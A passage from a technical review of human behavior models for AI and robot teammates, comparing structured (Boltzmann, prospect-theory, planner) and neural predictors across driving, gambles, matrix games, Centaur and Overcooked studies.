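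Exploring near people also has to be safe. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tests robots that explore within the limits of a safety controller, with both analytical and neural human models. This is difficult because the controller determines what is safe using the same human model that the robot is trying to improve. Some exploration strategies improved the human model and enlarged the set of states that the robot could safely reach.

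Another option is to make sure the training data includes cases where the robot influences the person. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, simulated a person and a robot arm reaching for two mugs and two bottles on a table. If the robot seemed to be going for a mug, a person who also wanted a mug switched to a bottle. In the training data, both arms started with random goals, so they often competed and the person often gave way. A small network learned this pattern.

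The robot then reached an object in 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds when its network didn't receive the robot's plan as an input. Collision rates were similar, at 1.9% and 1.5%. The robot was almost as fast with a stubborn person who never switched, and collisions did not increase. The collision rate rose to 3.8% with an adversarial person who went for whatever the robot seemed to want. The controller contributed to this robustness by preparing for a range of likely actions instead of relying on a single prediction. The study didn't compare the network with a structured predictor, but it shows that a network can learn to predict influence from suitable data.

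### Eight drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues altered the simulated driver to find out how much the structured model depends on being right. The 2019 version has seven altered drivers, and the revision adds an aggressive one. The table describes all eight and shows which method did better in the 2019 task once the network had plenty of on-policy data.

| Driver | How the driver differs from the structured model | Better in the 2019 task |
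|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Can't see cars in their blind spots | Structured model |
| Lane prediction | Doesn't know the other car's plan and swerves away if it angles slightly toward their lane | Structured model |
| Short-sighted | Plans only one step ahead | Network |
| Uneven distance | Wants more room in front and behind than at the sides | Network |
| Limited controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning | Structured model |
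| Blind-spot avoidance | Dislikes having a car in their blind spot | Structured model |
| Panicking | Has limited controls and stops at once if a car is less than two lengths behind | Network |
| Aggressive | Wants to stay in front of the autonomous car | Not tested |

The structured model's wins in this table are weaker evidence than they seem, because several of the alterations hardly mattered. A car coming from behind in the same lane spends little time in the driver's blind spot and should not trigger the lane-prediction swerve.

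Where an alteration did matter, more data helped only the network. With the short-sighted driver, the structured model was ahead at first but stopped improving after about 250 samples, when its car had learned to change lanes completely. The network overtook it at about 500 samples, and its car eventually learned to push the driver aside without leaving the lane entirely. With the panicking driver, the structured model's car barely got around the stopped vehicle, while the network's car changed lanes and passed at full speed.

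The 2020 merging task gave a different result. The structured model performed better at first with every altered driver. The network caught up in most cases, usually with data from idealized exploration, but didn't surpass the structured model. Several alterations make the driver slower or less forceful, which makes it easier to merge ahead. In those cases, the structured model led to the right action even though its account of the driver was partly wrong.

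Swamy and colleagues also trained both models on the original driver and tested them with the altered ones without retraining. The structured model generally transferred better. With the short-sighted, limited and panicking drivers, its car kept merging ahead and earned even more than with the original driver. The network predicted these drivers badly because their behavior took it outside its training data. The structured model also did better with the aggressive driver and the one with an obstructed view. With the blind-spot-avoiding and lane-prediction drivers, both models did about as well as before, because these drivers behaved much like the original.

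The transfer test reflects a common situation in which a designer trains on one group of people and deploys with another. But the altered drivers all followed variations of the structured model's own rule, which probably favored that model. Real drivers may differ in other ways. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), which studied pairs of drivers resolving a merge, found that they replan at particular moments and do not optimize continuously, even approximately or with noise. The structured model assumes that drivers replan at every step, and none of the eight alterations tests that assumption.

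### How wrong predictions led to better driving

In the 2020 version, the structured model sometimes earned more reward than the network because its predictions were wrong. It greatly overestimated how much the aggressive driver would brake. The planner considered only a short period ahead, and the error made merging in front of that driver seem worthwhile within that period. With accurate predictions, the merge would not have seemed worthwhile, even though it increased the reward over the whole drive.

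For example, suppose that a car scores 0 if it waits. If it merges ahead of an aggressive driver, it loses 4 points while the cars are close and later gains 10 through faster progress. A planner that looks ahead far enough to include the loss but not the later gain will wait if its model of the driver is accurate, and the car will score 0. If the model wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, the planner expects no loss and a small gain from merging, so the car merges and scores 6. If the planner looked further ahead, it would also merge with the accurate model. If the later gain were 2 instead of 10, the car would lose 2 points by merging under the wrong model.

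The structured model's advantage here therefore depended on how its error combined with the planner's short horizon and a reward that favored pushing in. Swamy and colleagues note that the same kind of error could combine especially badly with a short horizon in another task. They expect that black-box models, given enough data of the right kind, will overtake structured ones on average. The 2019 results with the short-sighted, uneven-distance and panicking drivers fit that expectation. Swamy and colleagues also stress that they tested one structured model in one driving environment with invented drivers, and that their results don't settle which type of model to use.

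Later driving simulations confirm that the planner affects which predictor works best. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined several predictors with two planners in 50 scenes where the paths of two road users crossed or merged. One planner used only each road user's most likely path, while the other prepared separate plans for several possible paths. The table shows some of the driving scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine safety, progress and comfort.

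| Predictor | Single-path planner | Multiple-path planner |
|---|---|---|
| True future paths | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer, the most accurate network | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR, a large network | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple physics, such as constant speed | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Simple physics predictions worked as well as any network's with the single-path planner, but worst with the multiple-path planner. The single-path planner caused collisions in 12% of the scenes even when given the true future paths, so better prediction alone could not have fixed the planner. The other road users replayed recorded movements and could not react to the car, so these tests could not measure its influence on them. The small differences between networks are also uncertain because the tests used only 50 scenes.

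*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* used simulated road users who reacted to the car. Measuring accuracy while the car drove with the predictor, instead of on fixed recordings, removed 77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving performance with one planner and 70% with the other. The predictor's speed also affected driving performance. When the more sophisticated planner had to run in real time, the driving score was 0.753 with constant-speed predictions and 0.637 with LaneGCN, a neural predictor that took 24 times as long to run. With 30 times as much time to plan, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742, respectively.

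However, measuring accuracy during driving would not detect the exploration trap, because a car that always waits can have a nearly perfect model of everything that happens around it. A tester would have to check what the model predicts for plans that the car rejects.

### Unrealistic drivers as training partners

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested driver models as simulated partners for reinforcement learning. They fitted three rule-based and three neural models to the same recordings of German highways. The rule-based models use fixed formulas with a few parameters to react to nearby cars. They are structured, but unlike the model in the merging study, they don't plan toward goals. Two other models accelerated and steered at random.

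The neural drivers imitated people poorly. Their crash rates in simulation ranged from 45% to 63%, compared with less than 0.1% for the rule-based drivers. Jiang and colleagues then trained a separate driving policy with each model and tested every policy with all eight types of driver, after refitting the drivers to other recordings. Policies trained with rule-based drivers generally did badly with neural ones, while policies trained with neural drivers still did fairly well with rule-based ones. Training with random drivers produced poor policies, so the difficulty of the training drivers was not enough by itself to produce a good policy.

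Matching the training partner to the test partner didn't reliably help either. The policy trained with the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based model, scored 26.9 when tested with the same type of driver. Five other policies did better, including all three trained with neural drivers.

These results don't show that training with neural drivers prepares a car better for real traffic. Five of the eight test drivers were neural or random and crashed often, so the average score favored policies trained with erratic drivers. The pattern was also less clear in a second task, in which a robot took an object from a simulated person's hand.

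The usual measures of realism were no better at identifying good training partners. Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by the policy a designer would have chosen by using it, from 0 for the best available policy to 1 for the worst. One measure compared the models with people on several features of movement, such as speed and acceleration, and averaged the differences. It scored 0 on the highway and 1 in the handover task.

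## Predicting recorded human behavior

Simulated drivers can show how a human model fails, but finding out which models predict people well requires recordings of real people. Researchers usually train a model on part of the recordings and measure how well it predicts the rest. They have run such tests on traffic, choices between gambles, games such as chess, Overcooked and Minecraft, and conversations in which a language model plays the user.

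People vary, so no model can predict them perfectly. If 70% of drivers turn left at a junction and nothing distinguishes them from the others, a model that has to name one direction will be right at most 70% of the time. Many studies avoid this limit by predicting the share of a group that will choose each option. A model that correctly predicts a 70% share has no error by this measure, although it would still be wrong about three in ten drivers if it had to predict each one's direction. An AI teammate has the harder task of predicting one particular person.

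Even a very good score on recorded behavior doesn't show that a model would help an AI work better with people. If merging cars always waited in the recordings, the score can't show whether the model is right about how drivers respond to a car that cuts in. A more accurate model may also leave the AI's decisions unchanged. To find out whether a team does better, researchers have to run a test in which the AI acts on its predictions.

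### Real traffic under three kinds of shift

Sun and colleagues compared a neural model with a structured one on INTERACTION, a dataset of real traffic recordings. Each model received 10 time steps of movement by a car and its neighbors and predicted the car's path over the next 30. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions.

The neural model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with extra layers for combining information about nearby vehicles. The structured model was a planner that used the trajectory version of Boltzmann rationality. It learned how much weight drivers give to five concerns: keeping to the speed limit, following the car in front at a normal distance, driving smoothly, staying clear of other vehicles, and reaching a short-term goal such as a stop sign. Each driver's best path depends on what the others do, so the planner started with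 the vehicles farthest from the target car and worked inward, predicting the target car last.

Both models did their training on one set of recordings. Sun and colleagues then tested them on similar recordings and on three kinds of shifted data:

- For new exits, the training data contained only cars that left a roundabout by one particular exit, 1,948 examples in all. The test included every exit.
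- For new maps, the models learned from 39,764 examples on one map, with all its exits, and the test used other maps.
- For noisy positions, the models learned from all the maps, and the test added random errors to the cars' recorded movements.

The table gives the errors in meters.

| Shift | LSTM, familiar data | Planner, familiar data | LSTM, shifted data | Planner, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
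| New exits | 0.53 | 0.72 | 2.96 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Noisy positions | 0.36 | 0.82 | 7.09 | 1.04 |

On familiar data, the LSTM was always more accurate, and with the larger training sets its error was less than half the planner's. The planner did not improve with more data, as one would expect of a model with only a few weights to fit. On shifted data, the LSTM's error grew by a factor of 4.6 to 20, while the planner's grew by less than a third.

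On shifted data, the LSTM often made absurd predictions, such as cars swerving toward the exit seen in training or driving through obstacles. Even on familiar data, it often predicted that a car waiting at a stop sign or in congestion would move forward. The planner handled these stops easily. Its worst mistakes came from its assumptions, for example when the recordings listed the wrong route for a car and the planner predicted that the car would follow it.

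That last weakness also helps explain the planner's success. Both models received the route each car would take, so neither had to guess the driver's destination. The planner couldn't depart from that route, so it couldn't make the LSTM's typical mistake of heading for the wrong exit. A real autonomous car would have to infer other drivers' routes, so the planner would probably lose some of its advantage.

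The networks were also basic, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They expected better designs and more varied data to improve neural predictors, but not to solve the problem of unfamiliar situations. The predictors that Bouzidi and colleagues tested in 2025 are far more capable than this LSTM, so the size of the gap in 2021 is weak evidence about current systems. The direction of the result seems more likely to hold, because it depends on what a model relies on in situations its data doesn't cover.

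### Detecting when to switch to the planner

If a network predicts better in familiar situations and a planner does better elsewhere, a car could use both, provided it can tell when the network is about to fail. Sun and colleagues tried four ways of detecting this:

- An ensemble consists of five LSTMs trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The car switches to the planner when they disagree about where the other vehicle will end up.
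- A generative method trains one network to produce fake movement histories and another to tell them from real ones. The car switches when a new history looks fake to the second network.
- A classifier learns to recognize bad predictions. For its training, Sun and colleagues labeled an LSTM prediction as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the average.
- An online check watches the driver for a few time steps and switches if the LSTM had predicted something very different.

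The table shows the error on shifted data, in meters, with each method.

| Method | New exits | New maps | Noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM only | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planner only | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Ensemble | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Generative method | 0.91 | not reported | 1.46 |
| Classifier | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Online check, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Online check, 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

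The 30-step check detected every failure, but only after the movement the car needed to predict was over. Of the methods that give an answer in time to be useful, the classifier did best. With new exits and new maps, it beat both the LSTM and the planner because it kept the LSTM's good predictions and replaced many of the bad ones. With noisy positions, it did no better than always using the planner. On familiar data, it was at most about a centimeter worse than the LSTM.

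The ensemble failed because its members often made the same mistake and so agreed with each other. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training method leads all five networks to learn similar rules. With new exits, the ensemble judged 83% of predictions correctly and the classifier 85%, but the ensemble's error was almost twice as large because it accepted some of the worst predictions. These percentages count a miss of half a meter the same as a miss of ten meters.

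The classifier works on a new map despite being trained only on familiar data, because its input includes the LSTM's prediction as well as the situation. The LSTM made enough mistakes in training for the classifier to learn signs of error that apply on any map, such as a path that leaves the road or a car that doesn't slow for a stop sign.

The classifier would miss a wrong prediction that looks normal, though. When a car is trying to merge, predicting that the other driver will make room looks as normal as predicting that they won't. The classifier might therefore do little to reduce the errors that matter most for interaction. Sun and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not test whether a car would drive better with any of these methods.

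### Choices between gambles

Laboratory choices are much simpler than traffic, which makes it possible to compare models across very different amounts of data. In a typical problem, a person chooses between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4. Prospect theory, the best-known structured model of such choices, gives each gamble the value

V = Σ π(p_i) · u(x_i)

where x_i is a possible payoff and p_i its probability. The function u gives the subjective value of a payoff and usually makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. The function π gives the subjective weight of a probability, and usually makes small probabilities count for more than they should.

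Theory helps a great deal when data is scarce. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel et al., 2019) reports a contest in which teams received people's choices in 210 problems and had to predict the choices in 60 new ones. Of the 20 entries, only one used no psychological theory, and it came 16th. The second-best entry used no machine learning.

The winner combined the two in a machine-learning system whose inputs included the predictions of BEAST, a psychological model in which people judge a gamble by its average payoff and by several kinds of mental simulation of what might happen. Plonsky and colleagues expressed each entry's accuracy as the number of people one would have to observe in a problem before their average choice predicted the next person better than the entry did. That number was about 24 for the winner, 23 for the runner-up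 and 15 for the entry without theory. The winner's predictions correlated at 0.96 with BEAST's, so machine learning had mostly made small corrections to an already good theory.

The order changes with far more data. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices online for 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They trained networks on about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the rest. Some networks had to keep the form of a classic theory and could learn only its functions, while others had more freedom. The table shows how often each network predicted the option that most people chose.

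| Model | What it learns from data | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | the function u, with probabilities taken at face value | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | the functions u and π | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | any relationship between the two gambles and the choice | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | two versions each of u and π, and when to use which | 84.2% |

The unrestricted network made the best predictions, but it needed a lot of data. On datasets the size of earlier ones, theories written by people predicted better than the networks. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because researchers never had enough data to support complicated ones.

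The network predicted choices better mainly because it could let the value of one gamble depend on the other, whereas prospect theory gives a gamble the same value whatever the alternative is. Peterson and colleagues used this finding to build the mixture of theories, which is almost as accurate as the network and much easier to interpret. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that makes losses count for more. Small networks take both gambles as input and determine the blend of the two functions.

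When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the mixture ignores the calculated values and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble. This rule may reflect who took part more than how people decide. Across problems where one gamble is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, the share of online participants who chose the better gamble mostly ranged from 62% to 97%. In the laboratory, it ranged from 84% to 100%.

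A network trained on laboratory choices predicts other laboratory choices well, with a mean squared error of about 0.005, but its error on online choices is about 0.027. Networks trained on online choices also do worse on laboratory choices. Assuming that 28% of the online participants guessed, and that the rest chose somewhat less consistently than people in a laboratory, removes more than half of the laboratory network's extra error. If attentive people take the better gamble 95% of the time, having 28% of participants guess lowers the overall rate to 82%. A human model trained on such data would learn to predict careless choices, and an assistant using it would underestimate a motivated teammate.

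Theory can still be useful when data is plentiful. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) trained a network on a large set of artificial choices generated by BEAST, then on human data. A newer hybrid, BEAST-GB, feeds BEAST's theory into a machine-learning system. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) reports that BEAST-GB generalizes well to experimental settings it was not trained on, where it predicted people's behavior better than direct extrapolation from their behavior in other settings.

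### Simple games against another person

Games differ from gambles because their payoffs depend on another person's choice instead of chance. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, studied games in which two players each choose one of two options at the same time. In their example, the participant chooses A or B, and the opponent chooses C or D. Each cell of the table lists the participant's points first, then the opponent's.

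| | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Participant chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The standard structured model combines Boltzmann choice with a limited depth of reasoning. A level-1 participant expects the opponent to choose at random, so A is worth 23.5 points on average and B 24.5. With β = 0.1, they choose B 52% of the time. A level-2 participant expects a level-1 opponent, who in turn expects the participant to choose at random. Against a random participant, C earns the opponent 11 points on average and D 4.5, so at the same β the opponent chooses C 66% of the time. B is then worth 27.5 points and A 21.5, so the level-2 participant chooses B 65% of the time. The full model also allows for dislike of risk. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice, the participant would choose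 B every time.

Zhu and colleagues generated 2,416 such games, counting each one from both players' sides, with random payoffs from 1 to 50. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people, who each played 20 different games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end. The researchers then trained a network to predict the share of people who would choose each option from the game's eight payoffs, and tested it on games left out of training.

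On a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for the network, the Nash equilibrium scored 22% and a version of the standard model with level-1 reasoning scored 82%. A model with three parameters therefore achieved all but about a sixth of the network's improvement over random guessing.

To find out what the structured model was missing, Zhu and colleagues kept its equations and let a network set some of its parameters separately for each game. The score rose to 96% when everyone was at level 2 and a network set both the participant's β and the β that the participant expects of their opponent, and to 97% when a network also set the depth of reasoning. The participant's own β mattered most. People come close to the best response in some games and choose almost at random in others, even when the same amount is at stake.

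The researchers then looked for features that make a game difficult. These included the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the equilibrium, how hard it is to weigh the advantages of one option against those of the other, and how much the payoffs vary. They combined the features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. In more complex games, people took longer and felt less sure, although the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. Their choices also depended less on which option was worth more.

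For a human model, this means β depends on the situation as well as the person. An assistant that estimates someone's β in easy situations will expect too few mistakes in hard ones. The hybrid model can correct for this and, unlike the plain network, show why it predicts a mistake. Its 97% is relative to that network, which may not capture everything that is predictable. People played each game once, without feedback, so the data don't show how they learn about a partner.

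### Chess and four-in-a-row

Much of the difficulty in chess is planning ahead, which the matrix games don't require. If a player has 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences of four moves. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues review how people plan with so many possibilities. They treat planning as a search through a tree of possible moves and use chess and four-in-a-row as their main examples of how AI methods could reveal more about it. Four-in-a-row is more complex than the tasks in most laboratory studies but simpler than chess.

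Several simpler experiments suggest what such a search should include. In one, the best plan required accepting a large early loss in return for later gains. People considered several branches of the tree but stopped exploring those that looked unpromising. In another, people traced a path through a moving grid of disks and earned more for larger disks. They planned several steps ahead, and when they had to cut back on planning, they preferred to look less far ahead or recalculate less often rather than calculate less precisely. Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe a model that searches a few steps ahead and then relies on values remembered from experience.

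A network can predict human chess moves nearly as well without an explicit search as with one. In experiments by Jacob and colleagues, adding a search to a network trained to imitate human moves raised its accuracy only from 42% to about 44%. The network had presumably learned from many games which moves people's planning tends to produce.

### Centaur, a model for any experiment in words

The models so far each cover one kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, which is meant to predict people's behavior in any experiment that researchers can describe in text. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions,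 followed by everything one participant encountered and chose. They added new weights equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's original weights and trained only the new ones.

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with structured models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. The table shows the cross-entropy in four tests of increasing difficulty.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
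|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around the task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option in a task that had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new people in familiar experiments, Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choices they made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It did better than these models in all but one experiment.

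The comparison favored Centaur in that Centaur received each participant's earlier choices and could adapt to them, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted each psychologists' model with a single set of parameters for all participants. Suppose that half of all people repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half switch 90% of the time. A model with one repetition parameter for everyone predicts a 50% chance that any person will repeat, and has a cross-entropy of 0.69. A model that adapts to each person's habit can get close to 0.33, even if it captures nothing else about the task. Adapting to individuals is valuable in a teammate, but a structured model fitted to each person could do it too.

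The test with a third option was also difficult for the structured model. It kept the parameters it had learned in a two-option task, whereas Psych-101 included tasks with more than three options. The structured model scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 from guessing among three options. In logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama, but the typical probability it gave to people's answers was about 19%, so it could not predict individual answers confidently.

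*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* calls Centaur's predictions impressive but questions where they come from. One possible shortcut is to continue the pattern in a person's earlier responses and mostly ignore the task. There is some evidence that Centaur does this. In the four tasks it predicts best, it generally still does better than the psychologists' models when the text leaves out crucial information about the task, so its accuracy there can't depend on understanding the instructions people were given. The same shortcut would be risky in an assistant because it fails when the situation changes and a sensible person does something new.

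But Centaur probably does more than continue patterns. Binz and colleagues had it simulate whole experiments, using its own earlier choices as the history. In a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. This is encouraging for simulated partners, which have to run on their own output. However, Binz and colleagues report such simulations for only three tasks, and the people in those tasks did not work with a partner.

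Another objection is that predicting behavior doesn't explain it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Psych-101 is a useful resource for training and testing language models, but that Centaur itself lacks a theory. Binz and colleagues see the model partly as a tool for finding theories. In their example, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fit the choices less well than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

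The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. A model that combines the two considerations instead of switching between them scored 71.7. It is as accurate as Centaur in this task and simple enough to write in one line. Zhu and colleagues used their network in a similar way, to measure how much a simpler model was still missing.

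### New people, new problems and new kinds of task

The studies differ greatly in how much data the models had and in how far the test was from that data.

| Study | Training data | New in the test | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble contest | 210 problems | 60 similar problems | Theory combined with machine learning |
| Large gamble experiment | about 9,000 problems | about 1,000 similar problems | Network, with the mixture of theories close behind |
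| Matrix games | most of 2,416 games | Remaining games | Network, with the hybrid close behind |
| Traffic, new exits | 1,948 examples | Other exits | Planner, or the classifier that switches to it |
| Traffic, new maps | 39,764 examples | Other maps | Classifier that switches to the planner |
| Centaur | up to 10.7 million choices | People, stories, options or domain | Centaur |

The amount of data explains the difference between the two gamble studies, but not why networks did well in matrix games and badly at new exits. Zhu and colleagues drew their payoffs at random from the whole range, so almost every test game resembled several training games. The LSTM, however, had no examples of cars taking any exit but the first. More cars from that exit would not have helped, but a few hundred from the other exits might have.

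Centaur seems to be an exception because it still had an advantage in logical reasoning, which Psych-101 left out. Binz and colleagues report that it also predicted people well in six other kinds of experiment entirely absent from that dataset, such as moral decisions and economic games. But Centaur started from a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, so even these tasks were probably not new to it in the way that another exit was new to the LSTM.

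Testing a model on different people can matter as much as testing it on a different task. In the matrix games, the same participants contributed to both the training and test data, and Peterson and colleagues drew their main test problems from the same online experiment as their training problems. They repeated their main findings with 1,000 more problems and new participants, who were also online volunteers. The laboratory data suggests the results would have looked worse with more attentive people. Most data on human-AI teamwork also comes from paid volunteers in short sessions, who may not play like someone who has worked with the same assistant for months.

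## Neural models given a rationality prior, tested with stand-in partners

A network that starts from the assumption that people are roughly competent might need less human data than plain behavior cloning, and still represent habits that a Boltzmann model can't. One method for building such a network applies Boltzmann rationality to whole policies, and another trains the network to play well before it learns from human data. Researchers tested both in Overcooked, but the AI's teammates were simulated, so the team scores indicate how well the AI would work with people only to the extent that the simulated teammates behave like people.

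### A probability for every policy

Laidlaw and Dragan assume that a person picks a policy once and then sticks to it. Their Boltzmann policy distribution gives each policy the probability

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following π. Good policies are common and bad ones rare. Because the person keeps the same policy, each action is evidence about later ones. The model starts with p(π) as its prior, updates it by Bayes' rule after every action, and predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible.

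In the commuting example, a policy is a set of three probabilities, one for each route. Suppose β is 1, J is the expected reward of one commute, and every set of probabilities is equally likely before reward is considered. The table shows the predicted chance that the commuter takes route A next.

| Days on route A so far | Boltzmann rationality | Boltzmann policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 35% |
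| 1 | 27% | 52% |
| 2 | 27% | 62% |
| 3 | 27% | 68% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% |

The last figure comes from Laidlaw and Dragan. The new model's predictions are less certain at the start. On the first day, it gives the best route, B, a probability of 46%, compared with 72% under Boltzmann rationality, because it averages over many policies that choose partly at random.

How fast the prediction changes depends on which policies are likely before reward is considered. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how much a typical policy mixes its actions in each state. At α = 1, every mixture is equally likely, as in the table. When α is close to zero, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state, so a single observation changes the prediction more. At α = 0.2, the value they chose for Overcooked, four days on route A would raise the prediction to about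 92%.

### Approximating the distribution with a network

In Overcooked, a policy needs six probabilities for every possible state of the kitchen, so no program can list all the policies. Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a network that takes the current state and a latent vector z of 1,000 random numbers. Each z produces a different policy, and keeping the same z for the whole game produces a cook with consistent habits.

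They also tried this in a small grid where a walker goes back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. Two numbers were enough. After training, one determined which way the walker went around the obstacle to reach the tree, and the other determined which way it went around when returning.

Training maximizes the average of β · J(π) plus the entropy of the policies, to bring the network's policies close to the Boltzmann policy distribution. The first term favors cooks who earn a lot of reward. Without the entropy term, which favors variety, the network could produce the same excellent cook for every z.

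Nobody can calculate that entropy directly. But it equals a constant minus a measure of how far the network's policies are from the Dirichlet ones, and a second network, the discriminator, can estimate that distance. The discriminator receives ten states together with the actions a policy takes in them. It learns to give high scores to policies from the first network and low scores to policies drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. If it learns perfectly, its score d(π) is the logarithm of how much more probable the policy is under the network than under the Dirichlet distribution. The first network then maximizes the average of

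β · J(π) − d(π)

If every z led to the same cook, the discriminator would learn to give that cook a very high score, and the penalty would outweigh the reward.

Using the model also requires estimating z from a player's actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods. One keeps a separate normal distribution for each number in z and adjusts all of them after every action. This can't represent the belief that a player walks either clockwise or counterclockwise but does nothing in between. The other method draws 50,000 policies, plays out one game with each, and trains a transformer (a network that processes sequences) to predict the next action from everything that has happened in the game, without estimating z. Like ToMnet, the transformer then adapts to a player through the actions it has observed. Training it requires a simulator and a known reward, but no human data.

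### Why Boltzmann rationality did no better than chance

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of real players in the Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination kitchens. In all three, neither Boltzmann rationality nor a self-play policy predicted better than random guessing among six actions, which has a cross-entropy of 1.79. The Boltzmann policy distribution with the transformer predicted almost as well as a clone trained on other recordings from the same kitchen, although it had only the current game, about three minutes long, to learn from. The version with separate normal distributions did worse.

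Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models, the lowest value at which the simulated cooks still earned a reasonable reward, rather than fitting it to people's actions. This is how Boltzmann rationality could predict worse than random guessing. Because β = 0 is random guessing, a fitted β can't do worse than random on the data used to fit it, and should hardly do worse on new data. The comparison therefore shows that a Boltzmann model that earns a reasonable reward predicts people badly, but not how well a fitted one would predict them.

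The main problem was probably that people often stood still. More than half of their recorded actions did nothing. If the next soup is worth 20 points and the discount factor is 0.99, waiting one step lowers the soup's value by 0.2. At β = 10, the model therefore makes waiting only e^(−2), or 14%, as likely as the best move, and less likely still if waiting also delays later soups. Because β controls all deviations from the best move, lowering it enough to make the simulated cooks as slow as people would also make them take so many wrong turns that they delivered almost nothing.

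When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the steps on which people stood still, Boltzmann rationality's predictions improved but were still worse than those of the clone or the policy distribution. They also trained a transformer on policies drawn from the Dirichlet distribution alone, with no information about reward. Its overall score was comparable to the clone's, but mostly because it kept predicting that people would stand still, and it predicted the other steps poorly. Overall cross-entropy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can predict how people cook, and the steps on which people acted are better evidence for the rationality assumption. On those steps, the policy distribution predicted the right action slightly less often than the clone.

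Adapting during the game was not enough by itself either. A network that started with random weights and trained on each player's actions as the game went on generally predicted worse than the policy distribution. Information about what the players wanted seems to have made the difference.

### Team scores and the missing benefit of memory

For each human model, Laidlaw and Dragan trained an AI as a best response and paired it with a proxy cloned from held-out recordings. The AI trained with a clone scored higher than the self-play AI in all three kitchens. AIs trained with Boltzmann-rational partners tended to do badly. The policy distribution needs no recordings from the kitchen and supplied a newly drawn cook for every game. AIs trained with it did better than the Boltzmann-trained ones in all three kitchens and approached the clone-trained AI, though they didn't beat it in Forced Coordination.

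Under the policy distribution, an AI should also benefit from remembering what its partner has done, since each simulated cook has habits to discover. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a version with memory for twice as many rounds, but it did only about as well as the version without memory. They suggest that policies with memory may be hard to train. Their first attempts to train one directly had not worked well, so they instead gave the AI the internal state of a separate prediction network.

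The test partner may also help explain why memory made no difference here. The proxy is a memoryless clone, so it lacks a real player's consistent habits, and an AI gains less from remembering the proxy's past actions. If this explanation is right, memory could still help with people.

### Starting from a network that can already cook

Before training, a clone's weights are random, and so are its predictions. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, treat this as a prior belief that people behave randomly. A clone with little data then has to spend much of it on learning how to make soup at all. People are usually closer to optimal than to random, so Yang and colleagues begin with the weights of a network that already plays well:

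1. Train a network by self-play in kitchens drawn at random from about 10^13 possible floor plans.
2. Copy its weights into the human model.
3. Continue training that model by behavior cloning, on human games from a small number of kitchens.
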